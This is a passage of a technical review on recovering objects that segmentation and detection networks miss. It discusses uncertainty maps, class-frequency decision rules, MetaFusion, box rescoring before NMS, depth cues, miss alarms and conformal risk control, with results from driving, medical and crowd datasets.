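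The error label for a segment doesn't show a small missed object inside it. If a predicted road segment of 200,000 pixels covers a missed object of 400 pixels and is otherwise correct, its IoU is 199,600/200,000, or 0.998. A perfect meta classifier would therefore call the road a true positive, and a perfect meta regressor would predict an IoU of 0.998. Better segment features can't help if the error predictor is trained on labels that mark the segment as correct.

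The pixel map still contains a patch of 400 uncertain pixels, and a method could search for such patches directly. However, it would again have many places to check, and it would work only if the model is uncertain at the pixels of missed objects.

Class imbalance can make a network look certain when it misses an object. Rottmann and colleagues name it as one cause of missed objects, since pedestrians cover few pixels even in images that show several of them. Suppose that, at some position in the image, 1% of the training pixels show a person and 99% show road. A new pixel at that position has an appearance that is ten times as common among person pixels as among road pixels. The odds of a person are 10 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.1, so a well-calibrated network assigns 9% to person and 91% to road. With 19 classes, the normalised entropy is only 0.10, so the network appears confident even though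 it misses the person.

The same imbalance helps to explain why false positives are easier to recognise. A network predicts a rare class only when the evidence outweighs that class's low prior probability. In many false predictions it only just does, so the prediction is uncertain. Misses can occur even where the network gives the rare class a very low probability, because there are so many such pixels. Among 100,000 pixels that a well-calibrated network rates as 99% road, 1,000 belong to something else, and they have the same uncertainty as the 99,000 correct ones.

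### Uncertainty over missed lesions and vessels

Medical scans provide a direct test of whether uncertainty rises over missed objects. PET/CT scans combine an image of where a radioactive tracer collects in the body with an X-ray image of the anatomy. Biswas, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models*, trained five networks of the same design to mark cancer lesions in them. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. For each *voxel*, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, the researchers measured how much the networks disagreed:

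*U* = *H*(average *p*) − average of *H*(*p*)

Here *p* is one network's probability of a lesion and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is its entropy. If all five networks give a voxel a probability of 0.02, *U* is 0. If two give 0.9 and three give 0.02, the average is 0.37 and *U* is 0.66 − 0.19, or 0.47. If the voxel is part of a lesion, the combined prediction misses it in both cases because the average is below 0.5, but only the second miss looks uncertain.

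In the validation scans, the median uncertainty was lowest for correct voxels, higher for missed lesion voxels and highest for false positives. The values for missed voxels also varied more. Measured by AUROC, uncertainty was significantly better at identifying false positives than misses.

The AUROC comparison is less informative about finding missed lesions than it seems, because it includes only voxels that belong to a true lesion, a predicted lesion or both. For misses, it measures whether missed lesion voxels are more uncertain than lesion voxels that the networks found. To find missed lesions, a doctor has to separate them from healthy tissue, which the comparison leaves out. Healthy voxels generally had low uncertainty, so including them might raise the AUROC. But a scan has millions of healthy voxels, and a small uncertain fraction of them could still produce more false alarms than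 there are missed lesions.

A second experiment is more informative because it counts the false alarms. Biswas and colleagues trained another set of networks that received the uncertainty map as an additional input. The table compares them with the original networks on 321 test scans.

| | Original networks | With the uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Missed lesion volume | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Falsely marked volume | 2.0 | 4.8 |
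| Dice, in percent | 62.0 | 61.7 |

The missed volume fell by about a third, so the uncertainty map probably contained useful information about missed lesions. But the falsely marked volume more than doubled, and the Dice score hardly changed. The falsely marked volume also rose in validation scans without any disease, from 35.2 to 44.8. In one published example, the original networks were uncertain about a region with no lesion, and the new ones marked it as a lesion.

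Missed objects can also be easier to flag than some false detections. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) segmented blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Uncertainty rose over thin vessels that the network missed, but some predictions were confident where the network mistook image artefacts for vessels. One uncertainty measure, computed by running the network on six flipped or rotated copies of each image, separated wrong pixels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for thirty dropout runs.

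The thin vessels were probably borderline cases. A vessel one or two pixels wide is close to the limit of what the network can resolve, so rotating the image can change whether the network detects it. An artefact that looks like a vessel still looks like one after rotation. The PET/CT result is therefore most likely to hold for tasks where many missed objects resemble ordinary background, and least likely to hold where the network almost detected the objects it missed.

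## Recovering missed objects by predicting more and filtering the result

Many missed objects leave a weak response in the base network, such as a low class probability or a low-scoring candidate box. An error predictor can only rate segments or boxes that the network has predicted. To recover some of the missed objects, a developer can first make the output over-sensitive, so that weak responses also become predictions. This adds many false positives, most of which a meta classifier then removes.

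### Dividing by the class frequency

In segmentation, the first step needs no retraining, only a different rule for choosing each pixel's class. The usual rule, called the *Bayes rule*, picks the class *k* with the highest probability *p*(*k*|*x*), given the image *x*. The *maximum-likelihood rule* picks the class for which the image is most typical, which is the one with the highest *p*(*x*|*k*). By Bayes' theorem,

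*p*(*x*|*k*) = *p*(*k*|*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *p*(*k*)

where *p*(*k*) is the share of training images that show class *k* at this position. Since *p*(*x*) is the same for every class, the rule simply picks the class with the largest ratio *p*(*k*|*x*) / *p*(*k*).

Suppose the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.80 for road and 0.10 for person. At this position, 35% of the training images show road and 1% show a person. Dividing each probability by the class's frequency gives 0.80/0.35 = 2.3 for road and 0.10/0.01 = 10 for person, so the pixel is labelled "person", provided no other class has a higher ratio. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02, the ratios would be 2.8 and 2, and the pixel would stay "road".

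The new rule keeps the person pixels that the Bayes rule already found, as long as "person" is the rarest class at that position, because the class with the highest probability and the lowest frequency always has the largest ratio of probability to frequency. Person segments can therefore grow or appear, but not shrink.

*Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) tested the rule on a Volkswagen dataset that includes motorways and country roads, where people are rare. On 200 test images, the share of people missed completely fell from 36% to 17%. But the number of predicted person segments rose from 289 to 857, although the images contain only 368.

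Some of the false segments come from measuring the frequency separately at each position. At positions where a class almost never appears in the training images, a tiny probability is enough to select it. Chan and colleagues therefore smooth the frequencies and set a lower limit of 0.00001, but even at this limit a probability of 0.0001 gives a ratio of 10. In the upper part of their images, the method labelled scattered pixels as pavement or traffic islands.

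### Setting the costs

Both rules are special cases of a more general one, which picks the label with the lowest expected cost. If *c*(*j*, *k*) is the cost of labelling a pixel *j* when its true class is *k*, the expected cost of label *j* is

Σₖ *c*(*j*, *k*) *p*(*k*|*x*)

If every mistake has the same loss, the Bayes rule minimizes the expected loss by predicting the most probable class. If overlooking class *k* has a loss of 1/*p*(*k*), the expected loss of a prediction is the sum of the ratios *p*(*k*|*x*)/*p*(*k*) over all other classes. Predicting the class with the largest ratio minimizes this sum, which is the maximum-likelihood rule. *Application of Decision Rules* uses the frequency of the predicted class in its formula instead of the true one, which would discourage predicting rare classes. In the example, overlooking a person has a loss of 1/0.01 = 100 and overlooking road has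 a loss of 1/0.35 = 2.9, so overlooking a person counts 35 times as much.

Class frequency is a poor measure of harm, which weakens the claim in Rottmann and colleagues' 2019 review that the maximum-likelihood rule avoids the ethical problem of choosing how heavily to weight each error. The rule would give twice as much weight to overlooking a person if the training images showed half as many people. In Cityscapes, walls, fences and poles are about as rare as pedestrians, so the rule would favour them about as strongly.

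A developer can also set the costs directly. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) compares equal costs with two deliberately extreme sets. The "altruistic" costs give priority to other road users, especially pedestrians, and the "egoistic" costs reflect only the passenger's safety and comfort. The table shows the results for person pixels in the part of the image where the road usually is.

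| Costs | Predicted person pixels that are correct | True person pixels found |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 41.1% | 99.8% |
| Equal | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Egoistic | 93.9% | 70.1% |

In the area where the pavement usually is, the egoistic costs found only 54.8% of the person pixels.

Chan and colleagues argue that every decision rule weighs human lives against other considerations, including the default rule, which treats mistaking a person for road as no worse than the reverse. They don't recommend particular costs for these errors. A German ethics commission demanded that protecting individuals take precedence over all utilitarian considerations. They note that, on a strict reading, this could mean the network must never mistake a person for anything else. A segmentation network gives "person" at least a tiny probability at every pixel, so under such a rule it would label the whole image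 "person" and be useless in practice. Surveys of public opinion could also guide the choice of costs, but the answers can differ strongly between cultures.

### MetaFusion for segments

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *MetaFusion*, added the second step, the filter. They first merged the 19 Cityscapes classes into 8 categories, so that "human" became rare compared with all the others. Their method then works as follows:

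1. Compute one segmentation map with the Bayes rule and one with the maximum-likelihood rule.
2. Find the human segments in the maximum-likelihood map that contain no pixel labelled human in the Bayes map. These are possible missed people.
3. Use a meta classifier to estimate whether each of these segments overlaps a real person. Its inputs are MetaSeg-style features, the segment's position and the classes around it.
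4. Add the segments that pass to the Bayes map, and leave the rest of that map unchanged.

The table shows the errors for human segments on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. The last row shows a simpler alternative without a meta classifier. It weakens the maximum-likelihood rule by replacing each frequency *p*(*k*) with 0.1 + 0.9 *p*(*k*), which brings the frequencies of common and rare classes closer together.

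| Method | MobilenetV2: false positives | MobilenetV2: missed | Xception65: false positives | Xception65: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule | 865 | 839 | 774 | 679 |
| Maximum-likelihood rule | 4,885 | 476 | 3,003 | 421 |
| MetaFusion | 1,606 | 553 | 1,272 | 508 |
| Weakened rule, no filter | 1,644 | 631 | 1,314 | 530 |

For MobilenetV2, MetaFusion recovers 286 of the 839 missed segments, or 34%, and adds 741 false positives. That is 2.6 false positives for each recovered segment, compared with 11.1 for the maximum-likelihood rule alone. For Xception65, it recovers 25% of the missed segments and adds 2.9 false positives for each one.

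The weakened rule is the fairer comparison, since it produces about as many false positives as MetaFusion. Compared with this rule, MetaFusion misses 78 fewer segments with MobilenetV2 but only 22 fewer with Xception65. Chan and colleagues explain that Xception65, the stronger network, is more confident, so the two maps disagree less often and the meta classifier has fewer examples to learn from.

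Recovering the last few segments also adds more false positives per segment than the average. When Chan and colleagues applied the filter to a slightly weakened rule for MobilenetV2, 1,247 false positives and 611 misses remained. The full rule recovers another 58 segments but adds 359 false positives, about six for each segment recovered.

Every version of MetaFusion tested on Cityscapes made more errors in total than the Bayes rule. With MobilenetV2, the full version made 2,159 errors and the Bayes rule made 1,704, so the full version is an improvement only if missing a person is at least 2.6 times as bad as predicting one who isn't there.

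By far the most important feature for the meta classifier was whether the segment touched a bicycle. This makes sense because a bicycle often has a rider, but it suggests that the filter may recognise missed cyclists more easily than missed pedestrians.

The method looked better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Chan and colleagues trained ten networks, each with 90% of the images of one class removed. On average, the Bayes rule missed 611 of the 1,000 test images of the reduced class and produced 39 false positives. MetaFusion missed 415 and produced 143, so total errors fell. This is probably because the class was rare only in the training images. The Bayes rule therefore relied on a class frequency that was too low for the test images, and dividing by that frequency corrected the mismatch. In Cityscapes, people are about as rare in the test images as in the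 training images, so there is no such mismatch to correct.

### Low-scoring pedestrian boxes

For boxes, the first step is to lower the score threshold. To count errors on KITTI's 1,152 test pedestrians, Riedlinger and colleagues kept YOLOv3 boxes with scores as low as 0.0001, applied NMS, and then used a meta classifier instead of the score to decide which boxes to accept.

At about 1,100 false positives, the score still missed more than 50 pedestrians, while the meta classifiers using dropout or gradient features missed almost none. The score does slightly better if both kinds of error count equally, so the meta classifiers are worth using only if misses are worse than false alarms, as with segments.

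A method can miss almost no pedestrians only if nearly all of them have a well-placed box that survives NMS, unless the count of misses excludes pedestrians without such a box. This may be easier to achieve in KITTI's street scenes than in dense crowds, where NMS often deletes good boxes.

### Rescoring before non-maximum suppression

Zhou and Jia studied such crowds in their CrowdHuman study of November 2026. By default, their Faster R-CNN reports only detections of people that score at least 0.4. They kept up to 1,000 candidates per image, with scores as low as 0.005, and trained the meta classifier on 1,024 images. They then used 512 other images to choose a threshold for each method, requiring that the method produce no more unmatched boxes on those images than the default detector.

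The 319 test images contain 7,246 people. The last column shows the net share of the default detector's misses that each method recovers.

| Method | Found | Missed | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default detector | 5,684 | 1,562 | – |
| Detector's scores with a tuned threshold | 5,802 | 1,444 | 7.6% |
| Tuned box fusion | 5,848 | 1,398 | 10.5% |
| MetaDetect-style rescoring before NMS | 6,002 | 1,244 | 20.4% |
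| The same rescoring after NMS | 5,719 | 1,527 | 2.2% |

Box fusion merges overlapping boxes into one instead of deleting all but the best. It uses only the detector's own scores but achieves about half the improvement, so a developer should try it before training a meta classifier.

Rescoring before NMS outputs 849 more boxes. It finds 318 more people and adds 50 unmatched boxes, while the other 481 boxes lie in regions that the evaluation ignores, so they count neither as correct nor as false. If many of those 481 are wrong, rescoring adds many more false boxes than the 50 counted.

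The order of NMS and the meta classifier matters because NMS keeps the box with the highest score. Suppose two people, each 40 pixels wide, stand side by side. One candidate box is 85 pixels wide, covers both people and has a score of 0.7. Another is 45 pixels wide, fits the person on the left and has a score of 0.6. All the boxes have the same height. The wide box has an IoU of only 40/85 = 0.47 with the person on the left, so it doesn't count as finding them, but its IoU with the narrow box is 45/85 = 0.53. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, NMS keeps the wide box and deletes the narrow one. If the meta classifier runs afterwards and rates the wide box at 0.1, the system rejects it and has no box left for the person on the left. If the meta classifier runs first and rates the narrow box at 0.8, NMS keeps the narrow box and deletes the wide one.

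The order may not explain the whole difference between 6,002 and 5,719. Zhou and Jia point out that the two versions also use different overlap thresholds for NMS and different score thresholds. Adding three features that describe the detector's nearby default boxes helped the version after NMS, which then found 5,856 people, but not the version before NMS, which then found 5,990.

### People gained and lost

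The totals don't show how many individual people a method loses. Zhou and Jia counted gains and losses for their other rescoring method, which uses 100 features and found 6,004 people. It found 430 people that the default detector had missed but lost 110 that the detector had found. Compared with box fusion, it gained 300 and lost 144.

It found 154 people whom the MetaDetect-style method missed, and that method found 152 whom it missed, so their totals differ by only two. Together, the two methods found 6,156 people, so a better filter could recover at least some of the people each one missed. Some of the differences may come from the evaluation, which can match a box in a dense crowd to either of two overlapping people.

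The improvement was smaller or absent on other datasets. MOT17Det contains video frames of pedestrians, and MIAP contains everyday photographs. Zhou and Jia trained the meta classifiers on CrowdHuman and didn't adjust them to these two datasets. RetinaNet had its own meta classifier. The next table shows the number of unmatched boxes in brackets.

| Detector and test images | People | Default detector | Tuned, detector's scores only | Rescored with 100 features |
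|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, CrowdHuman | 7,246 | 5,684 (1,342) | 5,848 (1,387) | 6,004 (1,366) |
| Faster R-CNN, MOT17Det | 4,491 | 2,981 (1,350) | 2,988 (1,570) | 3,030 (1,349) |
| Faster R-CNN, MIAP | 1,119 | 942 (787) | 934 (839) | 933 (845) |
| RetinaNet, CrowdHuman | 5,332 | 3,229 (534) | 3,520 (507) | 3,691 (566) |
| RetinaNet, MIAP | 1,119 | 802 (298) | 817 (361) | 831 (336) |

On MOT17Det, rescoring recovers only 3% of the default detector's misses. Its gain over a MetaDetect-style method comes from two of the seven videos, and it does worse than that method on the other five combined. On MIAP, Faster R-CNN detects fewer people after rescoring. With RetinaNet on CrowdHuman, rescoring recovers 22% of the misses, but tuning without a meta classifier recovers 14%.

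Rescoring adds little processing time. On a fast graphics processor, the rescoring methods took about 95 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for the detector's own scores. The MetaDetect-style method needed optimised code to reach this speed and took about 177 milliseconds without it.

### Filling gaps in a video

A lower threshold can only keep more of the responses that the network already computed for the image. Video adds evidence from earlier frames. If a detector finds a pedestrian in frames 1 to 3 and 5 but not in frame 4, the pedestrian was probably also present in frame 4.

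*False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (Maag, 2021) applies this idea to networks that predict a separate mask for each object. The method tracks every object and looks for tracks with a gap or a sudden end. It fits a straight line through the object's earlier positions and moves the last known mask to where the object should be now. For example, if a pedestrian's centre was at 100, 104 and 108 pixels in the last three frames, the method places a copy of the mask at 112 in the next frame. It adds masks this way for up to ten frames, or one second, and a meta classifier then filters the original and added masks together.

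The first step again produces many errors. On KITTI, the network YOLACT predicted 25,743 masks and the method added 14,694. Of all these masks, 32,114 had an IoU below 0.5. The meta classifier separated good masks from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.993, though easy cases probably raise this figure.

Maag compared the method with a plain score threshold, using the average precision over all thresholds. At a required IoU of 0.5, the method raised average precision on KITTI from 78.6% to 81.4% for YOLACT and from 91.2% to 92.4% for the stronger Mask R-CNN. On videos of pedestrian areas and shopping malls, the gains were 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points. When any overlap counted as a match, Mask R-CNN did slightly worse with the method on these videos.

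The added masks may account for only part of these gains, because the score threshold was used without a meta classifier. A more direct measure of their effect is how often YOLACT switched between finding and losing the same object. On KITTI, adding nearly 15,000 masks reduced these switches only from 379 to 352. A copied mask often doesn't help if the object has turned, stopped or left the image, or if the network's last mask was already poor.

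### Adding estimated depth

Some networks can estimate the depth of each pixel in a single photograph. A pedestrian or a cow on the road usually stands out in such a depth map, even if the segmentation network doesn't recognise it. In *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*, Maag and Rottmann (2022) trained a second network to divide depth maps into foreground (road users) and background.

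If either network marks a pixel as a road user, the combined map does too. If only the depth map does so, the pixel gets the road-user class to which the segmentation network assigns the highest probability. A cow may then get the label "person", which is wrong but much safer than "road". A meta classifier then removes doubtful segments.

All the networks that produce the segments were trained on Cityscapes, except the depth estimators, which were trained on KITTI. The table shows the average precision for road-user segments with the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ and the first of two depth estimators. The results in both columns use a meta classifier, so the gain comes from adding depth.

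| Test images | Segmentation alone | With depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| A2D2 (German cities, motorways and country roads) | 68.7% | 80.2% |
| LostAndFound (small obstacles on the road) | 40.1% | 46.2% |
| India Driving | 84.1% | 93.9% |

At equal precision, using depth increased the recall of road users by up to 2.7 percentage points on Cityscapes and up to 13.2 on the other datasets. But the outlines became less accurate, with mean class IoU falling in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 6 percentage points.

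The method failed for one combination, the weaker network DualGCNet on A2D2. Depth lowered the average precision from 48.6% to 42.2% and the share of road users found at 80% precision from 59% to 27%. Maag and Rottmann then retrained only the meta classifier, using about 100 labelled A2D2 images, which raised the two values to 82.6% and 81%. The depth map had thus supplied useful segments, but the meta classifier trained on Cityscapes classified them poorly. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to depth, because the 48.6% without depth comes from a meta classifier that was not retrained.

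### Objects that no filter can recover

A filter can only keep or remove the predictions it receives, so the system cannot find objects that the first step misses. The maximum-likelihood rule still missed 476 of the 839 human segments that the Bayes rule missed with MobilenetV2, and 421 of 679 with Xception65. Even a perfect meta classifier would therefore fail to recover about 60% of these segments.

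Rescoring boxes has a similar limit, because about a fifth of the objects that Faster R-CNN missed on COCO had no well-placed candidate box to rescore. The video method can't recover an object until the network has detected it at least once. Maag left objects that were never detected out of the test, and they made up up to 17.6% of all objects for YOLACT. Estimated depth can reveal an object of an unfamiliar kind, but it comes from the same photograph, so a pedestrian completely hidden by darkness is missing from the depth map too.

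MetaFusion also misses some people because it never passes them to its filter. Suppose the Bayes rule finds a man but misses the child beside him, and the maximum-likelihood rule joins both into one segment. Because this segment contains pixels that the Bayes rule labelled human, MetaFusion doesn't treat it as a possible miss and keeps the Bayes map there, which leaves out the child.

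## Image-level alarms and recall guarantees for missed objects

When the base network has no usable candidate for an object, neither rescoring nor filtering can recover it. A developer can still train a second model to raise an alarm when the detector has probably missed something, so that a car can slow down or hand control to the driver. The developer can also choose the score threshold so that the average share of missed objects stays below a stated target. This doesn't recover objects without a candidate, but the developer knows in advance how many misses to expect.

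### An alarm for missed traffic signs

An early alarm of this kind comes from Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?* They noticed that when their detector missed a traffic sign, its internal features usually still responded at the sign's position. Their alarm looks for such responses in four steps:

1. Take one of the detector's internal feature maps and keep the highest value at each position.
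2. Mark the positions with high values and draw a box around each connected area, ignoring places where the detector has already reported a sign.
3. For each area, record the highest value in each of the 4,640 channels of the detector's 33 feature maps of the same size.
4. Let a small neural network decide from these numbers whether the area contains a missed sign.

In training, an area counts as a missed sign if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box. Rahman and colleagues trained the detector and the alarm on Belgian images and tested them on other Belgian images and on German ones, with and without simulated rain and fog. They also trained an ordinary image classifier to find missed signs among the boxes the detector had rejected for low scores. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct when each method found 80% of the missed signs it could find.

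| Test images | Alarm from internal features | Classifier on rejected boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, normal | 90.0% | 49.0% |
| Belgium, rain | 89.1% | 40.8% |
| Belgium, fog | 76.5% | 26.0% |
| Germany, normal | 90.8% | – |
| Germany, rain | 83.0% | – |
| Germany, fog | 79.3% | – |

The 80% appears to cover only missed signs that left a well-fitting active area. If the detector misses 100 signs and 70 of them leave such an area, the alarm finds 56. Rahman and colleagues don't report how many missed signs leave no such area. The alarm can't find a sign that leaves no trace in the features, as with the drones that produced no camera events.

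The test conditions also make a high share of correct alarms more likely. The detector missed 25% of the Belgian signs in normal weather, 50% in rain and 60% in fog, so there were many misses to find. The 1,850 Belgian test images contain 2,162 signs, so most images probably show at least one, whereas a car drives past long stretches of road without signs. The number of false alarms on those stretches is unknown.

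To bring the miss rate in rain or fog back to 25% by lowering the detector's threshold alone, Rahman and colleagues would have had to accept every box the detector proposed.

### Asking only whether an image contains a miss

Several later methods predict only whether an image contains a missed object, without trying to locate it. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, tested the same alarm on both tasks, which allows a comparison. Their system runs a detector for body parts, such as heads, hands and feet, alongside the person detector. It raises an alarm when a detected body part doesn't overlap enough with any detected person.

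In the earlier street scene, this could reveal the boy behind the van if the second detector detects his head. It would work less well for the two friends, because much of the undetected friend's body may lie inside the other friend's box.

YOLOX missed at least one person in 3,221 of 11,691 COCO images. The body-part alarm flagged 1,283 of these images (40%) and 228 images with no missed person. When Schwaiger and colleagues replaced the body-part detector with a second ordinary person detector, the alarm flagged only 646 of the images with a miss (20%) and 110 without one. Two person detectors trained on the same data probably tend to miss the same people.

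The alarm was worse at finding images with false positives and flagged only 17% of them. A duplicate or badly placed box usually still contains body parts, so it is hard for the alarm to distinguish from a correct one. This is one of the few cases where misses were easier to flag than false positives.

The image-level count can make an alarm look better than it is. Suppose the second detector mistakes part of a shrub on the left for a foot, while the person detector has missed a woman on the right. The alarm counts as correct because the image contains a miss, even though it would direct attention to the shrub. The count also treats an image with one missed person the same as an image with ten missed people.

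In the stricter test, Schwaiger and colleagues counted a missed person as found only if a flagged body part lay on that person. From the number of missed people found, they then subtracted the number of flagged body parts that belonged to nobody. The result was positive, and on COCO it was up to nine times as high as with a second person detector. Such an alarm gives a location that a system can examine again, unlike an alarm that only indicates that somebody was missed somewhere in the image.

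### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, predict failures only at the image level. Their method, KGFP, compares the internal features of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. They label an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person in it.

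KGFP condenses each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training pushes the cosine towards 1 for safe images and towards −1 for unsafe ones. The system accepts an image if the cosine is above 0.843 (an angle of less than about 33 degrees). Zimmermann and colleagues chose this threshold so that the system rejects 5% of the safe images in a validation set.

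The table shows what share of the people in the accepted images YOLOv8 found. The last three columns come from COCO-O, a collection of images in six unusual styles or conditions, such as cartoons, tattoos and bad weather. The nearest-neighbour method rejects images whose detector features are far from those of safe training images.

| Method for rejecting images | COCO | Weather | Sketches | Average of all six |
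|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| Classifier on DINO features alone | 69.1% | 65.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |

On COCO, the share rises from 64.3% to 84.5%, but the detector finds no additional people. The increase comes entirely from leaving out images, and Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many were left out.

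Their figures imply that at least 24% of the people are in images that the system rejects. Out of 1,000 people, the detector finds 643. Even if all 643 were in accepted images, where recall is 0.845, those images would contain 643/0.845 = 761 people, which leaves 239 in the rejected ones. If the detector found half of the people in the rejected images, those images would contain 59% of all the people.

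The share of rejected images is harder to estimate. KGFP separates safe from unsafe COCO images with an AUROC of 0.929. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the system would reject about two-thirds of the unsafe images.

KGFP may also work partly by rejecting crowded images, where the detector is more likely to miss at least one person. If it missed each person independently with a probability of 35.7%, it would miss someone in 83% of images with four people. Rejecting crowded images raises recall only if people in crowds are harder to detect than others. They probably are, since they are often small or half hidden.

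The classifier that used only DINO features did poorly, which is some evidence against this explanation, since those features probably indicate whether an image is crowded. But the detector's own features may also indicate crowding, and KGFP uses both. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would involve rejecting the same number of images based on how many boxes the detector predicted, then comparing the recall.

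The comparison with the nearest-neighbour method is also uneven, because that method learned only from safe images while KGFP learned from both safe and unsafe ones. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the cosine with an ordinary classifier on the same combined features, recall was 83.7% on COCO and again 34.2% on COCO-O. Most of the gain therefore comes from training on both sets of features with failure labels, and little comes from the cosine.

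On COCO-O, KGFP's lead over the nearest-neighbour method shrinks to 1.4 percentage points, and it does worse on sketches. Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion that recall is 85% on new kinds of images as well, but their own results contradict this. Even in the images that KGFP accepted, the detector missed about two-thirds of the people on average, and 81% of them in cartoons. The team had expected unfamiliar images to trigger the alarm by default, since two unrelated vectors of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular.

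Part of the problem is probably the threshold, which was chosen on COCO and left unchanged. KGFP still ranked the COCO-O images fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.803 against 0.689 for the nearest-neighbour method. A stricter threshold would have removed more of the unsafe images, but choosing one requires labelled images from the new conditions.

### Combining several layers of the detector

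The layer-attention method *LFA*, from June 2026, uses only the detector's own features. It averages each feature over the whole image at four depths of the network, and a small transformer learns how to weight each depth. LFA is trained on images that were not used to train the detector, unlike KGFP, which was trained on images that YOLOv8 had also trained on.

Its AUROC for predicting whether a frame contains a miss ranged from 0.72 for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K to 0.91 for DETR on KITTI. A predictor that used only the detector's scores came within 0.02 of that AUROC for both detectors on BDD100K, but on KITTI it trailed by 0.06 for DETR and 0.11 for Faster R-CNN.

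The alarm threshold again matters as much as how well a method ranks the frames. For DETR on KITTI, *LFA* failed to flag 21% of the frames with a missed object, while a method that used only the last layer failed to flag 6%, despite its lower AUROC. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, *LFA* failed to flag only 3%, but its published F1 score implies that nearly a third of its alarms were false.

### Conformal risk control

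An alarm tries to judge each image, but it comes with no guarantee. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, guarantees an average instead. The developer runs the detector on *n* labelled calibration images that neither the detector nor any other part of the system has trained on. For each score threshold, the developer computes the share of objects missed in each image and averages it over the images to get the miss rate *R*. The rule is to use the highest threshold for which

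*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ target

With 999 images and a target of 10%, this becomes 0.999 × *R* + 0.001 ≤ 0.1, so the measured miss rate may be at most 9.9%. With 99 images, the limit is 9.1%. With nine images, the detector must not miss anything, and with fewer than nine, no threshold satisfies the rule.

The term 1/(*n* + 1) accounts for the new image. Suppose the developer could label the new image too and choose the threshold so that the average miss rate over all *n* + 1 images is at most 10%. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected miss rate is also at most 10%. In practice its miss rate is unknown, so the rule counts it as 100%. This can only lower the threshold, which can't increase the number of misses.

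The guarantee is an average over similar images and doesn't identify individual misses. A detector that finds every object in 900 of 1,000 images and none in the other 100 meets a 10% target for the average miss rate. The average also includes the random choice of calibration images, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold at which the detector misses somewhat more than the target.

Because each image counts equally, the share of all people missed can be much higher than the target. Suppose 90 images show one person each, and the detector finds them all. In another ten images with 50 people each, it misses half the people. The average miss rate per image is 5%, but the detector misses 250 of 590 people, or 42%.

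### SeqCRC

A detector can find an object and still place the box badly or choose the wrong class. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, therefore extend the method to three settings. Their version, SeqCRC, works on the boxes that remain after NMS:

1. Choose a score threshold that keeps enough boxes. If an image has five objects and four boxes remain, the shortfall is 20%. If five or more remain, it is zero.
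2. Match each true object to the nearest remaining box, and enlarge all boxes by a margin until they cover the required share of the objects.
3. Give each box a set of possible classes instead of one, and make the sets large enough to include the true class at the required rate.

All three steps use the same calibration images. To keep the guarantee valid, steps 2 and 3 use a slightly higher score threshold than the final system, which leaves them with slightly fewer boxes.

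Andéol and colleagues calibrated DETR on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on 2,500 others. With a 2% target for the first step, the average shortfall was 1.8%, and the system kept 18.9 boxes per image, compared with about seven annotated objects. A stricter version, which counts an image with any shortfall as a complete failure, kept 26.4 boxes per image.

The first step counts boxes without checking where they are, so five boxes on shrubs satisfy it for an image with five pedestrians. The 1.8% therefore doesn't mean that the detector found 98.2% of the objects. Andéol and colleagues observed that a good detector's highest-confidence boxes usually lie near real objects, and they describe stricter alternatives that check position.

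The second step does take position into account. With a 5% target, the enlarged boxes covered about 95% of the area of the true boxes, averaged over objects and images. This required the sides of the boxes to grow by 6% on average, compared with 58% when a box had to contain the whole object to count.

These are the best results for each step alone, and no single setting achieved all of them. The next table shows how the results depend on the rule for finding the "nearest" box, with targets of 5% each for position and class.

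| Nearest box according to | Box sides multiplied by | Classes per box |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Both | 1.40 | 8.7 |

If the rule uses only position, the nearest box may have the wrong class, so the sets must include about half of COCO's 80 classes. If it uses only class, the box nearest in class may be on the other side of the image and must grow enormously to reach the object.

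One box can cover several objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian beside a cyclist, the enlarged box around the cyclist may cover both, and the pedestrian then counts as covered under the guarantee. A car that keeps away from the whole box would avoid the pedestrian, but the detector's output wouldn't show that a second person was there.

SeqCRC also doesn't limit false positives, because it requires an error that can only fall as the score threshold decreases. Lowering the threshold can raise or reduce the share of correct boxes.

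### Methods that leave out undetected objects

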